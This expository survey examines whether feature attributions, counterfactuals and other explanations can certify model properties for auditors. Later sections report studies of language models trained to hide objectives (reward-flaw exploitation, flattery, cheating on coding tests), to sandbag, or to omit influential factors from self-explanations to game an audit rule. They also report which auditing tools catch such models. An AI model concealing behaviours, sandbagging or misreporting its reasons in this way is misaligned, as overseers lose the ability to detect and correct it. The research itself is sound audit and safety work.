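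Suppose the auditor adopts some rule for reading the scores, such as "a positive score for income means that more income helps". The rule has a worst success rate over all models in which more income helps near this applicant, and another over all models in which it hurts. The theorem is that these two rates add up to at most 100%, whatever rule she picks. Tossing a coin (50% and 50%) and always answering "helps" (100% and 0%) both reach that limit without using the scores.

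When a model's only input is income, completeness makes the score for income equal to the model's output minus its average output. If the model gives an applicant a 0.35 chance of repayment and its average is 0.60, income scores −0.25. Two models can both give this applicant 0.35, even though the estimate rises with income near the applicant in one and falls in the other. Both can also average 0.60, because we can adjust their outputs far from the applicant. Income then scores −0.25 in both models, so the auditor can't tell them apart by this score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because the counterexample can be a model in which only one input matters.

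The theorem applies only to classes of models that can behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, such as ordinary neural networks. It doesn't apply to linear models, whose behaviour most of these methods recover correctly.

A score of zero therefore doesn't mean the input has no effect. In the one-input model, income scores zero whenever the applicant's output equals the average, however steeply the output depends on income at that point. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work on cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure.

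For a small enough change in an input, the plain gradient correctly indicates whether the output is sensitive to it, because the gradient depends only on how the model behaves close to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can get this wrong even for changes that small. How small the change must be depends on the model, and for the applicant next to the spike it must be less than £400.

### Are trained models better behaved?

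One objection is that real credit models don't have £200-wide spikes. The theorems cover every function in a broad class, including bizarre ones, whereas training may produce much more regular functions. The theorems also mostly concern one explanation at a single point, and an auditor can ask for hundreds.

More explanations help only if each one is informative. Günther and colleagues expect that several informative explanations together could establish, for example, whether a model uses a discriminating feature. For an arbitrary differentiable function, however, a hundred gradients are as uninformative as one, because the repair in their proof can be made around a hundred applicants as easily as around one.

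The argument from regularity is better, and Bilodeau and colleagues tested a version of it. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data (including one on credit approval) and three of images. For twenty test cases per network, they raised and lowered one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the feature scores could predict both the direction of the change and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

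SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, did much better than guessing on some tables but not all. On images, no method did noticeably better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables are often quite simple, which would make local methods more reliable. The image result is weaker evidence against heat maps, because they treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people who read heat maps look at regions.

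Ordinary training seems to produce enough regularity for gradients and LIME to work some of the time, though an auditor can't tell in advance when. It doesn't seem to make SHAP work, at least for these questions. The lender could object that SHAP was never meant to predict what happens when an input changes, and that its scores correctly divide up the gap between this applicant's output and the average. That is a fair defence of SHAP, but it means the chart is not evidence of robustness.

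*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scoring features one by one fails even for very simple functions if they involve a single group of correlated features, although scoring the group as a unit can succeed. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that neither local Shapley values nor LIME reliably detects which features matter locally, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. Switching to another method may not help much. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and plain gradients, all approximate the model around a point and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error.

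The theorems don't cover some inputs that matter for fairness audits, such as gender coded as 0 or 1. Both sets of SHAP results assume inputs that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say their argument extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values, but gender coded this way has only two. For such an input, the auditor can test pairs of applications that differ only in its value.

A provider that wants its explanations to count as evidence could design its model to be regular, with limits on slope and curvature. Günther and colleagues cite image classifiers with low curvature and high accuracy, so regularity need not reduce accuracy much. The provider would have to document those limits, and the auditor would need some way to confirm them.

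Once she has such a limit, though, she may prefer to query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that samples altered inputs at random and checks whether the output moves. Suppose the auditor knows that the output never changes faster than the input, and wants to find out whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five queries give her a 90% chance of detecting this for one feature, with no false alarms. For ten features that vary together, she needs about 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially as features are added. The same limit on the model's slope doesn't help with SHAP, because the impossibility theorem still holds for functions that satisfy it.

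## Whether an auditor can check the explanation itself

So far the lender's explanations have mostly been true, but even a true explanation can fail to show whether the system has the property being audited. In a real audit, the lender chooses the explanation method, runs it, and benefits from a good verdict. Researchers have repeatedly shown that providers can manipulate post-hoc explanations, so the auditor needs a way to check the explanation before relying on it.

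In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish two settings. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the same thing from the explanation, as when a developer debugs her own model or a company builds a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial setting, interests conflict. For example, a bank may have to explain a loan refusal to an applicant who could use the explanation to challenge it, so the bank gains most from an explanation that nobody can contest.

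Most audits by outsiders are at least partly adversarial. A lender, for example, may want to know whether its model is fragile, but it also wants to pass. The auditor may receive the same chart that the developer used for debugging, but doesn't know how many other charts the developer made first.

### Many explanations, none of them false

An auditor who contests an explanation has to show it is wrong. Bordt and colleagues argue that she usually can't, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Several explanations can conflict even though each is correct by its own method's definition.

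Their experiments on small public datasets show how much choice this gives the provider. They used four methods to explain one model's prediction for one person in census income data. An exact version of SHAP gave the first input a high score, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the highest score to the ninth. The settings of a single method matter too. In a toy example with two groups of people, changing SHAP's background cases from one group to the whole population moved almost all of the score from one input to another. On German credit data with 20 inputs, a common type of model had over 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant.

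The provider also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote) made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP charts could differ even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. A lender with two equally accurate models could deploy the one whose explanations look less troubling, and an auditor might have no clear grounds to object.

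The methods measure different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. It helps in part if the auditor specifies the method, its settings and the background cases, because there is then a correct answer, which the lender can get wrong. But the auditor still can't judge the result by whether it looks sensible. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that the SHAP charts of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same model trained on random labels.

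### How many cases a check takes

The auditor can at least compare an explanation with the model's decisions, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how many cases this takes. They treat a local explanation as a region around the applicant plus a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions inside it. For an anchor, the region might be "two or more past defaults and an income under £20,000" and the rule "refuse". For LIME or a gradient, the region is a neighbourhood of the applicant and the rule is a linear formula. SHAP scores include neither a region nor a rule, so the auditor cannot run this check on the lender's SHAP chart.

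Four definitions set up the problem:

- the local loss of an explanation is the share of cases in its region for which the rule and the model disagree;
- the explainability loss is the share of all applicants whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a threshold that the auditor picks;
- the local mass of an explanation is the probability that a random applicant falls in its region;
- the locality of the explanation method, λ, is the smallest local mass among its explanations.

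If the auditor sets the threshold γ at 10%, and 3% of applicants receive an anchor that is wrong for at least 10% of the cases it covers, the explainability loss is 3%. Averaging the local losses would be simpler but would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

The auditor receives only n randomly drawn applicants, with the model's decision and explanation for each. A group of applicants who pooled their letters from the lender would have roughly the same information. To test one applicant's explanation, she needs other applicants in the region the explanation covers. If that region contains 5% of applicants, about 100 of 2,000 cases will fall in it. If it contains one in a billion, she will probably never see anyone there except the original applicant.

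Her estimate of the explainability loss has to be accurate to within ε₂, with some leeway for explanations whose local loss is within a fraction ε₁ of the threshold. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove a lower bound for tolerances under 1/48 and γ under 1/3, provided that at least one input varies continuously. Whatever procedure the auditor uses, there is some model and some explanation method with locality λ for which she misses this target with probability at least 1/3 if

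n ≤ c₀ / (max(ε₁, ε₂) · λ^(1 − c₁ · max(ε₁, ε₂))),

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. They also give a procedure that succeeds with high probability, for any model and method with locality λ, using about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. When the tolerances are small, both numbers grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

The proof of the lower bound constructs a case in which the auditor gains nothing by pooling a little evidence from each of many regions. It divides applicants into small boxes and explains every decision as "everyone in this box is accepted", but the model actually refuses some share of each box, drawn at random from one of two lists. With both tolerances at 0.01, each list contains 24 shares. Half of the shares on the first list exceed the auditor's threshold, compared with 13 of the 24 (54%) on the second. The shares on the two lists have the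 same sum, the same sum of squares, and so on up to the 23rd powers, so any set of fewer than 24 decisions from a box is equally likely under either list. The auditor therefore learns nothing about whether the explainability loss is 50% or 54% until at least one box contains 24 of her cases.

For a numerical case, take tolerances of 0.01 and a region that covers 3⁻¹⁹ of the population, or about one person in 1.16 billion. The constants in the proof are c₀ = 1/2592 and c₁ = 8, so the bound is

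1 / (2592 × 0.01 × (3⁻¹⁹)^0.92) ≈ 8.4 million.

With 8.4 million explained decisions, the auditor may still have a one in three chance of getting the answer wrong.

Regions this small can be unavoidable. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data that lie on three concentric spheres, where the model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, as in the German credit data, this fraction is the 3⁻¹⁹ above. With 30 inputs, the lower bound rises to about 207 billion cases.

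The spheres are contrived, and the lower bound applies to the worst model and method for a given locality, so an ordinary lender's explanations may be much easier to check. Anchors on tables with few inputs are the most promising, because the method is designed to find large regions. If every anchor covers at least 5% of applicants, with γ = 10%, ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.01, the second formula gives 210,000 cases, ignoring constant factors. A large bank has that many, but a group of rejected applicants almost certainly doesn't.

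Explanations must pass this check to be trusted, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that passing it is not enough. An anchor can hold for every case in its box without showing that the model treats women differently just outside it.

### More access, less need for explanations

An auditor who can submit her own inputs can invent applicants in the right region instead of waiting for real ones, but she has to know which invented applicants are realistic. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only way forward is a third-party auditor with more access to the model, possibly including its parameters or training data.

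Bordt and colleagues think that such an auditor should ignore the explanations. She must query the model even to confirm that the explanations have anything to do with it, and she could use those queries to test the property she cares about. They think the same even if she has the source code and training data. With the code, she can confirm that the lender implemented its method properly and chose sensible settings, which rules out some kinds of cheating. But she still can't establish that the lender sent the correct explanation, because there isn't one, and her own tests of the system would be more useful.

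This is true of most explanations, but not of a counterfactual that changes only the applicant's gender, which the auditor can confirm with a single query without trusting the lender. But a lender with something to hide will not send such a counterfactual, and the auditor can infer very little from its absence unless she knows how the lender chose what to send.

### Fixing the choice in advance

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, by Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), illustrates this with a lender, Bob, who has refused Alice a loan. He tells her that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He has also found that she would have been accepted if she were a man. Both counterfactuals are true, but Bob had said he prefers explanations that change the fewest features, and by that rule he should have sent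 the second. They define a counterfactual as cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher under the provider's real rule for choosing.

An auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding just one better counterfactual, but can rule it out only by considering every counterfactual the provider could have produced, which is rarely possible.

Hinns and colleagues tested how easily an auditor could catch a hypothetical provider that avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. They trained a random forest on census income data and searched for counterfactuals ten times per person, with a different random seed each time. The auditor had the code, the seeds and the provider's stated rule for choosing among the results. When the rule was to pick the closest counterfactual, she could see the cheating in the first ten people. When the rule was to pick the counterfactual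 with the fewest changes, she found nothing wrong in the first ten people, but the first 100 included eight for whom a better counterfactual existed. Many counterfactuals change the same number of features, so the provider could usually avoid the sensitive ones without breaking this rule. At a rate of 8%, a random sample of ten people would miss the problem 43% of the time, and the auditor would need to check 36 people for a 95% chance of catching it.

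If the provider doesn't disclose its seeds, measures of explanation quality are little help, because the explanations that hid the most sometimes scored better. Counterfactuals are usually considered better when they make fewer changes, and in 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the search that left sensitive features alone produced counterfactuals with fewer changes, on average, than the unrestricted search.

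Even if the provider discloses its full procedure, the auditor can rerun it and get the same explanation but can't tell whether the provider tried other procedures first or chose its ranking rule after seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing such choices in advance. Regulators and industries such as banking would agree on methods, ranking rules and reporting formats, and providers would declare their random seeds before running anything.

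Cryptography can enforce some of this. In the *ExpProof* system, a lender commits to its model and proves that it ran LIME correctly. The lender commits to a secret random number at the start, and the person asking for an explanation sends another with the query. Together the two numbers set the random seed, which determines which altered applicants LIME samples, so the lender can't rerun LIME until it likes the result. The lender can also commit to LIME's settings.

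Yadav and colleagues tested this on networks with two layers of 16 units and on forests of five or six trees, which are tiny even for credit scoring. They kept the proofs short by having the lender show that its linear formula is close to the best possible fit, instead of repeating the whole fitting process inside the proof. LIME's explanation is empty when an applicant is far from the decision boundary, because all the altered copies get the same decision. Their modified version first looks for a nearby point with the opposite decision and explains the model there, which raises the average time to produce a proof from 1.2 to 4.9 minutes.

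The commitment binds the lender only once it is made, and the lender may have compared many models and settings before then. Yadav and colleagues add that their system doesn't help if the model itself is corrupt. To rule that out, the lender would have to prove how it trained the model. They also say that an explanation's faithfulness and stability are separate requirements. An auditor can therefore confirm that an explanation was computed correctly and still not know whether the model has the property in question.

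They also cite work that uses the same kind of proof to verify a confidential model's accuracy or fairness directly. That seems a better use of the cryptography when the property has an exact definition, because an auditor who has a proof of the property doesn't need an explanation as evidence of it.

### When a language model explains itself

A language model can generate an explanation of which parts of an input influenced its answer, but the explanation may be wrong. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how to check such explanations when the auditor has the resources to check only some of them.

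They divide each input into factors. In a question about which of two candidates a manager will hire, the factors include the candidates' identities, their punctuality and the requirements of the job. The model answers the question and scores each factor's influence on its answer from 0 to 1. The true influence is the probability that replacing the factor changes the answer. The auditor estimates this probability from three replacements and penalises the model by the squared difference between its score and the estimate.

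Zhang and colleagues tested five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families on four benchmarks, and converted the penalties to a scale on which 1 is perfect. The models' self-explanations averaged 0.965 on school maths problems, but only 0.709 on questions about social bias and 0.458 on questions that require implicit reasoning. An explanation that gives every factor 0.5 always scores at least 0.75, so the self-explanations on the social bias and implicit reasoning benchmarks were worse than no information.

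If the auditor concentrates on the factors that a model reports as important, the model can score better by leaving out factors that matter. Suppose a factor changes the answer half the time. Three replacements can only give an estimate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so accurately reporting 0.5 incurs an average penalty of about 0.083 whenever the auditor checks that factor. Reporting zero avoids both the check and the penalty, so a model that maximised its expected score would do that instead. Adding a bonus for each reported factor doesn't solve the problem, because the model would then score better by reporting influence for factors that had none.

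The remedy is to choose some of the checks independently of the report. Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always chooses the report with the best expected score. When all the checks were chosen based on the report, the agent gave the true influence for 63% of factors and reported no influence for the other 37%. When none were, it was truthful about every factor. When 10% of the checks were chosen independently, with no increase in the total, it was truthful about 98% of factors.

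The 10% figure does not apply in every case. Zhang and colleagues prove only that honest reporting beats reporting zero for every factor once the reserved share passes a threshold, which depends on how influential the factors are. They searched numerically for partial distortions that would beat honest reporting and found none at 10% or more. If every factor changes the answer half the time, their formula gives a threshold of 25% with three replacements per factor and about 9% with ten. The simulated agent presumably needed less because most factors in these benchmarks changed the answer nearly always or hardly ever.

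It is also unclear how much real models respond to such incentives. When Zhang and colleagues showed the five models a menu of possible reports with the expected payoff of each, the models almost always switched from omission to honest reporting as the audit rule changed. When the researchers described only the rule, the models chose the honest report much less often. Over repeated rounds with feedback, the models' behaviour moved only weakly in the predicted direction. Current models may misreport their reasons mainly because they lack access to them, which no audit rule can fix.

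If the auditor investigates only the inputs with the longest bars, the lender also has an incentive to prefer a method that gives short bars to the inputs it doesn't want her to investigate. Checking a few inputs at random removes that advantage.

These checks can also miss real influences because they change one factor at a time. If two paragraphs of a document each contain the answer to a question, removing either one does not change the model's answer. The auditor would measure no influence for either paragraph, and would penalise a model whose explanation correctly cited both.

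## How well explanations reveal planted faults

An explanation that can't certify a property may still help an auditor find faults, and researchers can measure how often it does. They build models with a known fault, give people or programs explanations of those models without revealing the fault, and count how many find it. The best experiments also include fault-free models, to measure how often explanations lead to false alarms, and a comparison without explanations, to measure how much the explanations help.

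### What a clean result is worth

An auditor needs both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate to interpret an audit. In an invented example, 200 of every 1,000 models like the lender's have a certain fault, and an audit using explanations flags 60% of the faulty models and 5% of the sound ones. The audit flags 120 faulty models and misses 80. It also flags 40 of the 800 sound models and clears the other 760. A flagged model therefore has a 75% chance of being faulty (120 of 160), up from 20% before the audit. A cleared model still has about a 9.5% chance of being faulty (80 of 840).

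Other invented rates, with the same 20% starting chance, give these results:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a fault after an alarm | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 75% | 9.5% |
| 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| 22% | 5% | 52% | 17% |
| 96% | 5% | 83% | 1% |

A false alarm often takes the auditor only some time to rule out, because she can test a specific suspicion directly, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in gender. A clean result gives her nothing specific to test. She could repeat the audit, and if the two audits miss faults independently, a second clean result would lower the chance that a fault is present from 9.5% to about 4%. If the method misses the same faults each time, the second result would not lower that chance at all.

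### Image models

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers. For one of them, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs on photos in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog had a bamboo forest. The network told skies from forests with 97% accuracy in pictures with no animal, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. By one of their two measures, the heat maps from all 15 methods highlighted the background.

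The methods did worse on other bugs. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training images, the heat maps for those images looked much like the maps from a correctly trained network. When they reset the upper layers of a network to random values, one family of methods still produced almost the same maps.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw images, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the company should sell the model. With plain gradients, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds, though some testers still recommended the faulty one. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both. The testers firmly rejected models with the other bugs, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. Since the testers had the heat maps throughout,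 we can't tell from the study how much the maps added to the predictions.

An auditor usually doesn't know which fault to look for, or which inputs would expose it. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) criticises experiments that show people only inputs containing the bug, because this assumes somebody has already picked the right inputs.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case by training models on X-rays and dog photos in which one class always carried an irrelevant signal: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal moved more than 85% of other images into that class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

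To measure false alarms, they gave tagged images to both faulty and sound models and compared the heat maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On hand X-rays, the faulty model's plain gradient maps had a similarity of 0.65 to the ideal map (1 means identical), and the sound model's maps scored 0.56 even though that model ignored the tag. On dog photos, the sound model's maps were closer to the ideal (0.76) than the faulty model's (0.71). An auditor who treated a highlighted tag as proof of a fault would therefore have rejected the sound model as well as the faulty one.

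They also compared the two models' maps on X-rays without a tag, which are the maps an auditor would see if she didn't know about the tag. For three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak on their scale. So the maps differed, but an auditor with only one model has no fault-free version to compare it with, and a map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag.

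This time their study of users had a control group. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and warned some of them about possible spurious signals. The participants rated models with the help of a heat map, a ranking of influential training images, a method called TCAV that scores concepts chosen by the user, or the predictions alone. These are the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely" recommend:

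| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for participants without a warning, because none led them to reject the faulty model. That seems slightly harsh, since heat maps and concept scores lowered the median rating for the faulty model by a point without lowering it for the sound one. But a rating of 3 is noncommittal, and an auditor who gives it has not detected a fault. The only group that rejected the faulty model had both the warning and the concept scores.

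*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations expose unknown signals, and concludes more hopefully that some explanations may. Tests with people are scarce in some fields. *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in computer security by Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), found user studies in only 14% of cases.

### Detecting that something is wrong

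An explanation might reveal that a model is unusual even if nobody can tell what the fault is. Denain and Steinhardt tested this without human judges in *Auditing Visualizations* (2022). They trained 12 normal image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, and assembled 24 anomalous ones. For each model they produced visualisations of 50 images, using four heat-map methods and one that draws what a layer of the network responds to. A method detected an anomalous model if that model's visualisations were further on average from the normal ones than those of any normal model.

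Ten of the anomalous models had "stark" anomalies, such as training on very noisy images, and each method detected nine or ten of them. Most of these models also had visibly lower accuracy, so an auditor could have spotted them without a visualisation. The other 14 had subtler anomalies, and the methods detected between four and seven:

| Subtle anomaly | Models | Detected by the worst method | Detected by the best method |
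|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the output) | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Class number printed on some training images | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The method that found all six backdoors found only one of the four models trained with printed numbers. Integrated Gradients found all four of those models but only one backdoor. An auditor who doesn't know which fault a model has can't choose the right method to find it.

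The results for the models with a missing class count most against the visualisations. These models had zero accuracy on that class, so an auditor could have found the fault in a table of accuracy by class.

This test is designed to raise no false alarms on the 12 normal models. A thirteenth normal model would still have at least a one in 13 chance of scoring above all of them, which implies a false-alarm rate of at least about 8%. The best method detected half the subtle anomalies. With those rates and the invented 20% starting chance of a fault, a clean result would still leave about a 12% chance of one.

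The heat maps did better at identifying the images on which a backdoored model misbehaves, with scores of 94% or more (chance is 50%). However, Denain and Steinhardt cite later work by Stephen Casper and colleagues (2023), in which most such methods could roughly locate a planted trigger but failed to beat a simple baseline.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

For language models, researchers test auditors with auditing games, in which one team trains a behaviour into a model and another team, which doesn't know the behaviour, tries to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams different levels of access to a model trained to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. Three of the teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. The game showed that auditors can find such an objective,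 but four teams are too few to estimate reliably how often auditors would miss one. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

Games with human auditors are hard to repeat, because the auditors can't forget the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an automated auditor, an agent built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Meta's open language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours that it usually didn't admit to when asked. Some versions flattered every user, and others favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses at the behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct.

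This benchmark is the main source for the claim that methods using only outputs often beat automated work with internals. These are some of its overall success rates:

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, with automatic prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with automatic prompts | No | 53.2% |
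| Answers whose first words the auditor chooses, with automatic prompts | No | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without automatic prompts | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

With the five tools that use internals, the agent's average success rate was about the same as with chat alone. Honesty steering lowered the average because steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent followed the false leads. The other four tools averaged about three points above chat alone. They included sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features with readable labels, and activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

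Tools that use a model's internals helped a lot with some behaviours. On one set of models biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one run out of 16 with chat alone, eight with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. But it succeeded in 15 with either of two tools that use only the model's outputs. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no tool using internals helped, while the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs with simulated user messages and automatic prompts.

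The tools differed in their prompts as well as in whether they used outputs or internals. The three winning tools used an extra language model to write many varied prompts, and without it they did no better than chat. Three of the tools using internals worked from 50 generic prompts. So the benchmark mostly shows the value of trying many different prompts, which might also help tools that read internals. The output-only tools also require more than a chat window, since the provider must let the auditor send raw text or choose the first words of an answer.

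Another reason is that the agent often failed to use the evidence it had. In models that cheated on coding tests, sparse autoencoders picked up features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that coming up with the right guess is harder than checking it.

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure a false-alarm rate. An agent that must always give ten guesses would also give ten about a sound model, so its guesses count as alarms only after someone has confirmed them.

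Output-only access isn't always the most effective. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which it was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### When the model's own account is unreliable

A tool can also seem to reveal something about a model's internals that the auditor could have learnt by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to separate what can be learnt from the internals from what can be learnt by asking. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, using a planted rule that depended on one to four of them. The task resembles the lender's, though their scenarios concerned car purchases, films and safety policies. A third of the models learnt to explain their real rule, a third learnt to explain a false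 rule that used other fields, and a third had no training in explanation.

The auditor, a pair of language models, saw ten decisions and sometimes the output of one tool. It then had to predict decisions on new inputs. The table gives its accuracy:

| What the auditor had | No training in explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
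| Plus the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Plus relevance patching, a method related to gradients | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanations of itself were truthful, asking it worked at least as well as any tool. When they weren't, only the gradient methods helped consistently, by about three to five points. Circuit tracing, which maps how parts of the network influence one another, didn't help, although it is the closest of these tools to a mechanistic explanation.

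Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on such gains. A tool can raise the best possible accuracy in predicting the model's decision on a new input by at most √(*I*/2), where *I* is the information that the tool's output adds about that decision beyond the observed decisions and the model's own explanation. If the tool only repeats what the auditor could have learned by asking the model, *I* is 0 and the tool cannot raise that accuracy.

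To see why most tools failed, the researchers checked what determined the score each tool gave a field. Whether the planted rule used the field explained more than half the variation in scores from relevance patching, but about 2% of the variation in scores from the logit lens. The logit lens reads off the words that a network's intermediate layers favour, and nearly half the variation in its scores came from which field it was scoring. It could detect that the model was processing a car's colour, for example, but not whether the planted rule used the colour.

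Gradient methods were better at naming the fields in the rule than at predicting decisions. On a score that penalises both missed and wrongly named fields, relevance patching reached 78%, compared with 62% for the ten decisions alone. This helps an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses gender. For rules with four fields, though, every method's predictions were right only 57–61% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

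The auditor could often do nearly as well without access to the model's internals. A simple program, given only the fact that the rule was a decision tree, took a vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions and scored 77.1% on models with no training in explanation. Knowing the form of the model helped almost as much as having its gradients. Relevance patching had an advantage of about ten points when the auditor had only three decisions, but this shrank as she got more, so the tool is least useful to an auditor who can query freely.

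### Are planted faults like natural ones?

All these detection rates are for planted faults. An auditor is looking for unintended ones, and she can't assume that a tool detects both equally well.

Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network, and warn that faults emerging more diffusely may be harder to spot. However, researchers trained these models not to disclose their behaviours. A hospital model that learns to recognise the X-ray machine instead of the fracture has had no such training, so its fault may be easier to find.

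The best evidence that tools do worse on natural behaviour comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for odd behaviour in ordinary language models and worked out its causes by editing prompts. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had apparently caused the error.

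They then asked an agent to predict whether a given edit would change a given behaviour. The false claims were ones an investigator had thought worth testing, so the agent couldn't succeed by accepting every plausible claim. It had the conversation, either alone or with one of three tools that read activations. All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours, but none improved the agent's predictions on either of two models. Agents built on three companies' models got the same result, so a weak agent probably doesn't explain it. The tools usually picked up both the feature and the behaviour, but one of them explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

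This test is about predicting causes, which is not quite the same as finding faults. An auditor who can query the model would try the edit rather than predict its effect. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that intervene on the model. Still, the contrast with the earlier games suggests that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that were not planted.

Detection also depends heavily on how researchers plant the fault. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat alone by more than about two percentage points. An auditor therefore can't assume that a tool's detection rate on one kind of fault holds for another. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studies models with planted faults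 in medicine and proposes training them to meet several measures of realism at once. It finds that these measures correlate with how well audits of the models go, but it doesn't show that realism is the cause, and it warns that researchers could over-optimise the measures.

Even so, a miss rate can only be measured with known faults. An auditor who finds six natural faults in a model can't say what fraction she found, because nobody has the full list. Even the natural behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues studied were limited to those their own screening had caught. Zhong and colleagues add that failure on planted faults is informative even if the faults are unrealistic, since a tool that can't recover a simple rule is unlikely to work in a real audit. This argument is convincing when a tool fails, but it doesn't show that a tool that recovers planted faults will also find natural ones,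 which the auditor needs to know before she can rely on a clean result.

The auditor can make the planted faults more relevant by having them put into copies of the model under audit. Denain and Steinhardt call this kind of test a "counteraudit". Someone independent would prepare faulty and sound copies of the lender's model and give them to the auditor without saying which were faulty. Her results would give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for that model and those faults.

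In the invented example, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault to 1% only if the auditor misses no more than about 4% of faulty models. To show with 95% confidence that she misses so few, she would have to examine 74 faulty copies and find the fault in every one. Even then, the result would apply only to faults like those in the copies.

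## Robustness: closest counterfactuals and certified margins

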